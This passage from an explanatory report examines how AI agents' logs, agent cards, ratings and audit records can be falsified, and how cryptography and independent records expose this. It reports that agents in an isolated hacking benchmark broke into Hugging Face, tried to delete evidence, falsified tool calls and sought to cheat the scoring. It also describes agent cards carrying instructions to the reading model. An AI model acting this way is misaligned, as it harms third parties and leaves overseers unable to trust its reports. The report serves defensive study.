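A harness can give false information to the model as well as the auditor. In a separate test with mini-swe-agent, the researchers changed failed test results to passes before the results reached either the model or the log. The ledger's copy of the model traffic then agreed with the log, because both contained the false results. The record of processes revealed the change because it included the test program's exit code, which indicated failure. This check detected the change in all 11 runs that had a failure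 to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The compromised refund tool that misreports what it paid would need the same kind of check, against the payment service's own records.

The ledger doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes, and it records the last tool result of a run only as success or failure, because the harness never sends that result back to the model. It also works only if the operator is honest and the harness has no other route to the model. All five harnesses write code in short sessions, so the detection rates may not hold for an agent that works for days in a company's business software.

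Few operators could make such a comparison today. Dai and colleagues had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found none. No human rechecked this finding, and the audit left out closed products such as Claude Code.

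### What the agent's own log is good for

A self-written log is still very useful when nobody has tampered with it. In *Hearsay*, the three models identified the fault the agent had worked on in 74–91% of runs when they had the harness's log, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. But they did nearly as well without the log, at 70–86%, when they had the outside record of processes and files plus the harness's terminal output.

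The main advantage of an agent's own log is that it can contain the prompt, the context and the reasons that the model gave. An operating system's records might show that an agent deleted 400 files, but not whether the user had asked it to. *AgentSight* argues that system-level tools can't tell a harmless task from a malicious one without knowing its purpose. If a planted error message leads a repair agent to install a malicious update, investigators also need the text that the model read to find out why.

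Prompts and replies can also be recorded outside the agent's process. The proxy in *Hearsay* captured them, and the model provider held identical copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. Only the harness can directly record its own activity between messages, such as which approval it checked before paying a refund or why it retried a request. However, *Auditable Agents* reports that existing logs often omit retries and approvals.

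The reasons a model writes in a log may also not be what drove its behaviour. They are most useful as leads for an investigator to check against other records.

An agent's log is more convincing when it counts against the agent or its operator. In another of Zhao's examples, the log records an external email but no valid authorisation for it. The mail gateway confirms the delivery, and the authorisation server has no matching approval. The agent's own entry is valuable because it establishes that the agent sent the email, which the gateway alone couldn't do because people could send from the same account.

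## Spoofed identity, capability and reputation signals

Usually only an agent's operator can see its logs, so a stranger deciding whether to hire the agent has to rely on trust signals such as the provider's description and customer ratings. These are often easier to falsify than logs, because an attacker can write many of them without breaking into a system.

### How one agent chooses another

Suppose the online shop's refund agent gets a complaint in Portuguese and needs a translation agent. It might find one through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different organisations could work together. Under A2A, each provider publishes an agent card, a file describing its agent, at a fixed address on its website. The shop's agent starts with a list of candidate addresses, which could come from a user, a settings file or a registry.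 It downloads each card and adds the text to its model's prompt. The model then chooses an agent to call, normally without a person reading any of the cards.

Other signals can influence the choice too:

| Signal | Who writes it | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The agent's provider | Software can check the format and any signature |
| Registry entry | Whoever registers the agent | The registry can check that changes come from the entry's owner |
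| Rating | Anyone the platform allows to post one | The platform can require proof of a purchase |
| Badge | Supposedly an auditor, though an agent can display any badge it likes | A buyer can ask the auditor |
| Confidence score | The agent itself | A buyer can compare past scores with results |

If the shop's agent sends each message to whichever translator reports the highest confidence, it rewards translators for exaggerating. A confidence score can also be useless without any dishonesty. Canale's small triage model, for example, reported 0.9 for every answer.

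Vendors that exchange trust scores could also inflate their own deliberately. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) leaves this problem for future work, but suggests that vendors attach signed measurements and logs to every score change. This would make a false score easier to investigate, but if the vendor also writes the measurements, it can falsify those too.

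### Misleading agent cards

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included an instruction that, for questions about such agents, "Einstein should be the top recommendation", which is closer to aggressive advertising than to hacking. However, the reviewers judged only the text, so a dishonest operator's card that described an honest service would have counted as benign.

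The paper sorts the possible manipulations into ten types, in three groups:

- Some try to influence the choice directly. The card might contain instructions to the model that reads it, unsupported claims to be the best, or text asking an automated security checker for a favourable verdict.
- Others misrepresent what the agent does. The card might list false skills, skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together, or skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose, such as a weather assistant that trades cryptocurrency.
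- The rest help a bad card get past checks. They include lookalike characters, large amounts of padding, web addresses that lead somewhere unexpected, and missing or contradictory fields.

According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, earlier work by Deshmukh and others showed in a test setup that altered cards can send an orchestrator (an agent that delegates work to others) to an attacker's address. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' own experiments measured how well a defence recognises altered cards. They didn't include an orchestrator, so they don't show how often each manipulation would change an orchestrator's choice.

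The defence, SECCARD, examines a card before the orchestrator reads it. It first checks that all required fields are present. It then applies fixed rules to detect warning signs such as instructions, superlatives, invisible characters and very long descriptions. Finally, a separate language model reads the card and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so an attacker who fools it can cause a wrong label but doesn't gain access to anything.

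To test the language model, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 benign cards and made ten altered copies of each, one per type of manipulation. They also tested it on the 310 real cards, counting the 28 suspicious or malicious ones as untrusted. The table shows six of the nine models they tried.

| Model | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Unaltered originals flagged (of 60) | Untrusted real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) |
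|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

(The first column uses a stricter test than the third. Half of the altered cards counted as caught only if the model called them malicious, while for real cards "suspicious" was always enough.)

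The results on real cards are a better guide to daily use than GPT-5.5's impressive 97%. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 real cards, 14 of them benign, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 100, 73 of them benign. A shop that rejected every flagged card would turn away many honest providers, and having a person review them all would lose much of the benefit of automation.

The attacks also didn't adapt, since nobody rewrote a card after the model had caught it. Canale's attacker improved its results against a weaker model by rewriting cards this way. SECCARD's model reads only the first 6 KB of a card's text, so an attacker could put the harmful part after that. The rule about long descriptions might catch this, and the shop could give its orchestrator the same shortened text.

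A more basic limitation is that the defence can only find text that looks wrong. It would miss a thief's card that says "translates customer emails from Portuguese, £2 each", because that text looks normal.

### What a signed card proves

A2A lets providers sign their cards but doesn't require it. A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. This helps against an attacker who breaks into a provider's website and replaces its card, as long as the provider keeps the key somewhere else. The shop also has to know which key belongs to the provider, and it has to reject unsigned cards, or the attacker could leave the signature out.

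An attacker who sets up a new website can sign a false card with a new key, and the signature will be valid. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for software that fetches data from the web, which can prove that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it is raining. It adds that a trustworthy source is often good evidence that the data is right. Signatures are useful to buyers for much the same reason, because they connect a card to a provider whose reputation the buyer can look up, but this only helps if the reputation is genuine.

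### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing the identities and reputations of agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company is meant to control. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and defines one registry for identities, one for customer feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the activity in the identity and feedback registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May. They found no working version of the registry for independent checks.

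By then people had registered 173,473 agents, but most entries were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The same description of an AI trading agent appeared in 49,187 entries.

Almost anyone can rate an agent in the feedback registry, whether or not they have used it. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and authorised operators, but it identifies them by their account, so an owner can rate the agent from a new account. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Submitting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base.

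Suppose a translation agent has 20 honest ratings that average 3.0 out of 5, for a total of 60. Its owner adds 20 false fives. The total is now 160 over 40 ratings, and the average is 4.0. At the Base price, this costs about five cents. In general, raising n honest ratings with average m to a target t takes

n(t − m) / (5 − t)

false fives. A target of 4.5 would take 60 of them, or about 16 cents.

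As with the refund counts, the median would help only until the false values outnumbered the honest ones, which here would take 21 false fives.

ERC-8004 is easier to manipulate than a five-star system because it has no fixed scale. Depending on its label, a value might be a score out of 100, a response time or revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Under the standard, software should choose which reviewers to count instead of averaging everyone's ratings, but the standard provides no list of trustworthy reviewers.

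### Detecting fake reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Xiong and colleagues looked for this by tracing how reviewers' accounts were funded, since a new blockchain account needs somebody to send it coins to pay its fees. They traced each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source, on the same blockchain or across several, and recalculated each agent's score without them.

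| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents with both kinds | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

On BSC and Base, the usual result of removing the flagged ratings was that an agent had no score left at all.

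On Ethereum, the problem was worst among the agents customers would be most likely to consider. Of the 253 rated agents with a valid file and a listed service, 205 (81%) had at least one flagged rating. Flagged ratings made up 61.1% of all ratings for the 253 agents, compared with 41.4% for all rated agents on Ethereum. Of the 205 agents, 61 had only flagged ratings. Among the other 144, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers deliberately target agents with real services. Such agents may instead attract more ratings of every kind, which would make at least one flagged rating more likely but wouldn't explain the larger share of flagged ratings.

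A rival or a third party could have submitted the ratings, so the 81% figure doesn't mean that 81% of these providers cheated. The figure also depends on how accurate the detector is, and Xiong and colleagues don't report testing it on reviewers whose owners they knew.

The detector could flag innocent people. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange might look like one group. As described in the paper, the method excludes funding from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) because many unrelated people may use the same one, but the paper mentions no similar exclusion for exchanges. A platform that pays its customers' first fees could cause the same error.

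Some groups behaved in ways that make this innocent explanation unlikely. On the BSC blockchain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings there, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. These clearly weren't the independent opinions of 20 customers. But a score of 70 is an odd choice for someone trying to inflate a reputation, and flagged ratings on BSC tended to lower agents' scores. An automated testing service with several accounts might produce the same pattern. The evidence that most of the ratings aren't independent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are fraudulent.

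The detector can also miss fake accounts because it ignores funding from smart contracts. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave a perfect score to ten agents. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. The researchers found this group only by separately tracing who had operated the contract. An attacker could also avoid detection by funding each account from a different source.

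Xiong and colleagues didn't investigate whether anyone lost money because of a false score. The sums at stake were probably small. Among the agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received 70 cents.

### Why cheap identities weaken ratings

Accurate ratings can also fail to protect customers if a dishonest agent can discard a bad reputation by leaving the system and rejoining it. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) calls this whitewashing.

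*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's choice between earning fees honestly and stealing what customers have entrusted to it. A better reputation and a longer record each bring the agent more business. After stealing, it has to start again with less business.

A simplified example, with percentages from the paper's simulations, shows how the cost of a new identity affects an operator's choice between honesty and theft. An agent handles £1,000 a month for its customers. It charges a 6% fee, or £60, and could steal 70% of a month's money, or £700. Its operator values £1 next month at 95p today. If the business stays at the same level, honest fees are worth 60 / (1 − 0.95) = £1,200 today. That is more than the £700 from a single theft, so the operator would stay honest if stealing meant it could never trade again.

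Now suppose the operator can open new identities for c pounds each, and a new one immediately attracts £100 of business a month. After the first theft, the operator can steal £70 every month, each time under a new name. A monthly sum that starts next month is worth 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times its amount today, so this plan is worth

(700 − c) + 19 × (70 − c) = 2,030 − 20c

Theft is worth £2,030 if identities are free, which is more than honesty is worth, but only £1,030, less than honesty, if each identity costs £50. Theft and honesty are worth the same when an identity costs £41.50. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the cost of an identity includes the trouble of winning back customers as well as any registration fee.

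Fake ratings make the problem worse because they help a new identity attract business sooner. If a few cents' worth of fake ratings of five brought each new identity £500 a month instead of £100, an identity would have to cost more than £307.50 to keep the operator honest.

A better reputation can also make theft more attractive to a less patient operator. Each extra £1 of monthly business adds 70p to what the agent can take. It also adds £1.20 to the value of staying honest if the operator values next month's pound at 95p, but only 60p, less than the gain from theft, if the operator values it at 90p.

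Gatta and colleagues also found that forcing a thief to start again under a new identity generally deterred theft better than letting it continue under the old one. This is compatible with the case against identities that are easy to create, because deterrence depends on how much business the thief keeps. A lasting identity deters theft only if customers treat a theft as a reason to leave, and one theft may barely change an average rating. An agent with 1,000 ratings that average 4.9 will still average about 4.896 after one victim gives it one star.

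These results are theoretical and include no data on how real agents or their operators behave. The model also assumes that the operator cares only about money. But its main conclusion, that a bad rating matters less the cheaper it is to start again, depends on little more than the arithmetic above.

### Circular verification

Agents can also make each other look trustworthy. In circular verification, an agent's evidence for a claim depends on the thing in doubt.

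*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test of whether two agents could resist a false claim that their owners' accounts had been compromised. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking for confirmation on Discord, a chat service, through the supposedly compromised account. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support. An attacker in control of the account would also have said that everything was fine, so the reply was not evidence that the account was safe.

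Certificates can also give false assurance. If agent A certifies agent B, B certifies C, and C certifies A, a buyer sees three certificates, but those certificates contain no outside evidence if one attacker controls all three agents. Nguyen and colleagues describe how false assurance could also arise by accident. In their scenario, an agent's summary contains an invented fact, but the automatic check times out and the summary goes through as validated. Later agents then trust the false summary more than the original source.

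Agents can also inflate their usage figures. *Internet 3.0* (2025), a proposal for ranking agents by reports of their use, warns of "usage pumping", in which colluding agents call one another repeatedly to appear popular.

A buyer can guard against this by tracing each endorsement to its source and counting the independent sources instead of the endorsements. For a badge, the buyer could contact the auditor through an address that the agent didn't supply.

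### Making a false reputation expensive

One remedy is to make identities costly, for instance by requiring a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. Suppose the payment agent in the earlier example has to deposit 30% of its monthly business. Each theft then gains it only 40%, and repeated theft is worth £1,160 even if identities are free, just below the £1,200 from honest work. But an honest agent has to tie up £300, and if it could have earned £3 a month with that money, honest work is worth only £1,140, less than theft. A deposit of 35% would be enough to make honest work pay better again. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits could defeat their purpose if they grew so large that honest work no longer paid. Deposits also require somebody to decide when an agent has cheated.

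Another remedy is to accept ratings only from customers who have paid. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Reviewers can already attach proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 93% of ratings with such proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Checking would also be difficult, because 668 of the 669 ratings on Base that cited a payment code pointed to payments into one shared holding account, which doesn't show which agent earned the money.

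Even a genuine payment is weak evidence if the reviewer and the agent have the same owner. The owner can pay £100 from one account to another and lose only the fees. Requiring payment therefore helps most when part of each payment goes to someone else, such as a marketplace that takes a commission.

The third remedy is to rely on trusted issuers, such as banks, marketplaces or company registers, to confirm who is behind an agent and limit each business to one identity. This would make it much harder to create fake reviewers in bulk and would give customers someone to sue.

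One objection is that this brings back the central authorities that blockchain registries try to avoid. An issuer can make mistakes, charge high fees or exclude people unfairly. Allen and colleagues list avoiding reliance on trusted third parties among the cryptocurrency movement's values, but they add that many of its projects are "decentralized in name only".

The objection is strongest for people whom no issuer would accept. It matters less to a shop that wants a translator, because the shop already depends on a bank and a company register. ERC-8004 also doesn't really avoid the need for an authority, because buyers are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, and most will probably leave that to a rating service. One such service, Helixa, already calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average.

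Buyers could limit the power of any one issuer by accepting several, as shops accept several payment cards. But a dishonest provider would then only need to find the most careless accepted issuer, so buyers would also have to judge the issuers.

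## How false records change what overseers can conclude

An organization that has chosen its agents carefully still has to decide every week whether to keep using them, and it bases that decision mostly on their records. A clean record should reassure the organization only to the extent that misconduct would have left a trace.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the shop's refund agent misbehaves in 1% of weeks, for instance by paying a refund to an accomplice. A monitor reads the agent's log each week and raises an alarm in 95% of weeks when the log records misconduct, and in 2% of honest weeks.

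Over 10,000 such weeks, 100 include misconduct. If the log records all of it, the monitor flags 95 of those weeks and misses 5. It also clears 9,702 of the 9,900 honest weeks. The shop therefore gets 9,707 clean results, 5 of them wrong. The probability of misconduct after a clean result is 5 / 9,707, or about 0.05%, a twentieth of the original 1%.

If 60% of misconduct leaves no record, the log looks just like an honest week's in 60 of the 100 bad weeks, and the monitor clears about 59 of them. It also misses 2 of the 40 weeks with recorded misconduct. The clean results now include 61 bad weeks out of 9,763, or about 0.6%. The shop sees the same log format and monitor as before, but a clean result now lowers the probability of misconduct by less than two-fifths.

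Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general answer. Let p be the probability of misconduct before anyone looks, u the share of misconduct that leaves no record, d the monitor's detection rate for recorded misconduct, and f its false alarm rate. A bad week then produces a clean result with probability

c = u(1 − f) + (1 − u)(1 − d)

and the probability of misconduct after a clean result is

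pc / (pc + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The table applies this to several cases, and also gives the probability of misconduct after an alarm.

| Case | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The log records all misconduct | 0.05% | 32% |
| 10% goes unrecorded | 0.15% | 30% |
| 60% goes unrecorded | 0.62% | 17% |
| 60% goes unrecorded, but the monitor catches everything recorded | 0.60% | 17% |
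| All of it goes unrecorded | 1% | 1% |
| The log records all misconduct, but an attacker triggers alarms in 500 more honest weeks | 0.05% | 12% |

As the fourth row shows, even a monitor with perfect detection would lower the risk only from 0.62% to 0.60%, because it can't detect actions missing from the log. Reducing the unrecorded share to 10% lowers the risk far more, even with the original monitor.

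The example assumes that each bad week contains one harmful event and that the monitor's test results hold for real misconduct. An attacker who controls the harness can raise u by omitting entries and lower d by rewriting others to look routine. An outsider may be able to lower d with a planted cover story or raise f with false evidence.

Falsifying records can change the shop's estimate of how often the agent misbehaves, but not the actual rate. If the shop got its 1% estimate by counting recorded cases, and 60% of cases go unrecorded, the true rate is 2.5%. The probability of misconduct after a clean result is then about 1.6%, which is higher than the shop's estimate before the check.

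The 60% figure is invented, and the shop can't find the real one by inspecting the log. A log can be false even if it passes a cryptographic check, as in the *Hearsay* experiment.

For this reason, Zhao proposes audit rules that require different evidence to support a claim than to reject it. Suppose an auditor is testing the claim that all of an agent's emails met a policy. One authenticated exception is enough to reject the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every email. With neither, the claim is undecidable, even if the log shows no violations. This is a sensible standard for an audit, but a shop that must act today needs a probability. A risk of 0.6% might be acceptable for small refunds but far too high for an agent that moves millions.

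### Acting on a false record

Blocking an action affects one transaction at a time. Suppose the shop refuses a second refund on any order. If the harness omits the first refund from the log, the shop will allow a second one, and if someone plants a false record of a first refund, the shop will refuse a customer who is owed money. The shop will probably discover the wrongful refusal sooner, because the customer will complain, while an accomplice who was paid twice will keep quiet.

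Pausing an agent can be justified even when misconduct is unlikely. Suppose a pause costs the shop £500 in staff time and prevents £20,000 of further losses if the agent is misbehaving. The pause is then worthwhile whenever the probability of misconduct exceeds 2.5%. After an alarm, the probability is above that threshold in every case in the table except the one where all misconduct goes unrecorded. When the attacker adds false alarms, the shop is still right to pause the agent after each alarm, even though the agent is honest in 88% of those weeks.

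An attacker who can plant evidence can exploit this policy to keep an honest agent out of action, costing the shop £500 each time. The attacker may want the pause itself if the agent's job was to catch fraud. But if the shop responds by ignoring alarms, a hidden or dismissed theft can continue. The shop could reduce both problems at lower cost by suspending large refunds, leaving order lookups running, and copying the logs before anyone restarts the agent.

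Operators often widen an agent's permissions after a long clean run. How much evidence a long run provides depends on why some misbehavior goes unrecorded. Suppose that 1% of agents are bad and misbehave every week, and that each bad act independently has a 60% chance of leaving no record. Ten clean weeks then reduce the probability that an agent is bad to less than 0.01%, because a bad agent would almost certainly have left a record by then. Suppose instead that 60% of the bad agents always use a route the log doesn't cover, such as a scheduled job. After ten clean weeks, the probability is still 0.6%, about the same as after one, because the log can't record what those agents do. An operator who relies on the clean run would widen their permissions too.

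An invented failure leads overseers to trust an honest agent too little. The agent keeps its narrow permissions, people go on doing work it could have done, and the operator may replace it with a worse agent. This harm is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong.

An invented log entry can do the most damage to attribution, which means deciding who caused an incident. Suppose money has gone missing, and the only suspects are the refund agent and an intruder, who are equally likely to be guilty. The log contains an entry blaming the agent, which would appear 95% of the time if the agent did it. If the intruder can write to the log and, when guilty, would plant that entry half the time, the probability that the agent is guilty is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or 66%. If an identically worded entry comes from a system that the intruder can't reach and that wrongly names the agent only 1%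 of the time, the probability is 99%.

An intruder can also frame an honest agent by deleting a genuine approval, so that the agent appears to have acted without one. Zhao's rules let an auditor treat a missing approval as a violation only if the approval log is complete. An operator who wrongly blames the agent might retrain or discard it while the intruder keeps the stolen password.

When a company reports to an authority, errors from false logs can spread outside the company. If a false log hides an incident, other victims get no warning and may not preserve their own records in time. If it records one that never happened, investigators waste time and an innocent provider may lose customers before anyone corrects the report. Useful evidence can disappear while a company waits for certainty. The company can instead report early, separating what it observed from what it infers and stating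 who wrote the records behind each conclusion.

### Three investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in an environment it intended to keep isolated. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each investigated, using different records.

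Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, credits the discovery of the intrusion to a system in which language models triage security telemetry. The company then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and separate real damage from decoy activity. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and said it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

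According to a later timeline from Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on an outside machine that the agent had taken over. They retrieved only some of those logs and deciphered most of the encrypted commands. They then matched the actions with logs from Hugging Face's platform.

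That matching was important because the agent had full control of the outside machine and could have altered what it stored there. However, Hugging Face's platform logs could confirm only what happened on its own systems. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly notes that the company's finding of no bulk extraction of data in the logs examined doesn't establish that no data got out. It also describes a 30 July correction, in which Hugging Face clarified that an unknown third party had set up the software on the outside machine and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another benchmark. Without the correction, readers might have blamed CyberGym's developers.

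OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside the company's research systems, which at first had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches are strong evidence that the intrusion came from OpenAI's systems, since anyone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to plant matching traces at both companies.

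OpenAI had received a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, when a monitoring tool detected them scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a software package server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The record was accurate, but OpenAI acknowledges that leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. Stopping that test might not have prevented the intrusion, which came from later runs.

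The third investigation took place at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The team used a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents wrote the messages, and OpenAI's systems recorded the transcripts. OpenAI supplied both, and the team couldn't collect data directly from the company's infrastructure.

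To estimate how much was missing, the team took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' working environments reset. If the missing activity were random, its absence would distort the overall results very little, as in the second row of the table above. But some agents had tried to remove evidence of their own actions, so the gap might not be random, although the team found no case in which an agent succeeded.

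Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsification. They also couldn't rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI copied it only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. They considered such changes unlikely, since they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

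The choice of transcripts also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a much broader set, which led the team to substantially revise its report.

Even then, people couldn't read it all. The investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The team noticed no deliberate deception but wasn't confident it would have noticed any. An investigator with complete, genuine logs would still have had this problem.

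Different records may also explain a disagreement about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which had the agents' commands, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. The METR and Redwood team, which also had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Written reasoning can mislead, but here it gave the team more evidence about motive.

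### What the rules ask of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement doesn't apply yet. According to Zhao, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products that EU product safety law already regulates (Annex I). A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

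The basic duty in Article 12 is that a system must be able to keep records. It doesn't address whether the entries are true or complete, so a log that an agent could falsify might satisfy it, though other parts of the Act could still apply. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Article 14 offers some indirect help by requiring that the people overseeing a system can understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An overseer who knows that the agent writes its own log has a reason to look for another record.

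Two technical standards deal with logging in more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. In September 2026, Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting logging guidance. Operators shouldn't assume that following either document protects them from falsified records. They should check whether the current text requires both protection against later changes and a test for missing events, because a log could pass the first and fail the second.

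OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a voluntary list of the ten main security risks for AI agents. According to Zhao, the 2026 edition recommends that operators log the arguments that determine what an action does, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor could then expose some false entries more easily, for example by comparing the named recipient with the mail gateway's records. An IETF draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields do not include these arguments. Neither set of fields can reveal an event that was never logged.

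## Signing, chaining and anchoring logs

Suppose the refund agent's log records a £400 refund, and someone wants to change it to £40. Cryptography can make that change detectable, but how well it works depends on who makes it. Someone who alters the entry as it crosses the network is fairly easy to expose. An intruder who has taken over the machine that writes the log is harder to expose, and the shop that owns the machine is the hardest.

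Signing, chaining and anchoring protect a log entry only after it is written. They can't correct a false entry or recover an event that was never recorded.

### Signatures

The harness signs each entry with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the digital signature. If a single character of the entry changes, the check fails.

As with signed agent cards, a valid signature shows which key signed the text. Someone without the key can't alter an entry or forge a new one, even with full control of the collector or the store. However, each signature covers only its own entry. An intruder can delete the £400 refund, or copy an old entry to make one refund appear twice, and all the remaining signatures will still be valid.

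Numbering the entries before signing them lets an auditor detect gaps and duplicates, but not the removal of the latest entries, because the auditor doesn't know what the last number should be. An intruder who steals the signing key can sign false entries with any number or date.

Instead of a signature, many logging systems use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the entry and a secret key. A MAC takes much less computing time than a signature, but the auditor needs the same secret key to check the tag and could use it to forge one. A MAC is therefore good enough for a company that audits its own machines, but less useful for convincing a customer that the logs are genuine.

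### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. In a hash chain, each entry's value depends on the entry and on the value before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

A toy version of H multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the refund in pounds, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 1.

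| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 7 × 1 + 40 = 47 | 47 |
| 2 | £400 | 7 × 47 + 400 = 729 | 50 |
| 3 | £25 | 7 × 50 + 25 = 375 | 84 |

Now an intruder changes the second refund to £40. An auditor who recomputes the second value gets 78, but the log has 50. If the intruder replaces the 50 with 78, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 86 and the log has 84. The intruder then replaces the 84 with 86, and the whole chain is consistent again.

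An intruder who alters an entry in a hash-chained log must also recompute every hash from that entry onward, which takes a computer very little time. The change is detectable only if somebody kept the original final hash in a place the intruder can't reach.

The choice of hash also matters. With the toy function, the intruder could have kept the final value at 84 by changing the third refund from £25 to £23. SHA-256 makes a substitution like this infeasible.

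The harness could protect the whole chain with one signature on its final value. But it has to store the signing key somewhere, and an intruder who finds the key can rewrite the chain and sign it again. A hash chain also can't expose an entry that was false from the start, as in *Hearsay*.

### Erasing old keys

A log has forward integrity if an intruder can't rewrite entries made before the break-in without being detected. Bellare and Yee described this property in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey published a well-known logging scheme based on the same idea in 1999.

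The logging system and the auditor start with the same secret key, k(1). After the system has tagged entry i, it computes the next key with a function F that nobody can practically run backwards:

k(i + 1) = F(k(i))

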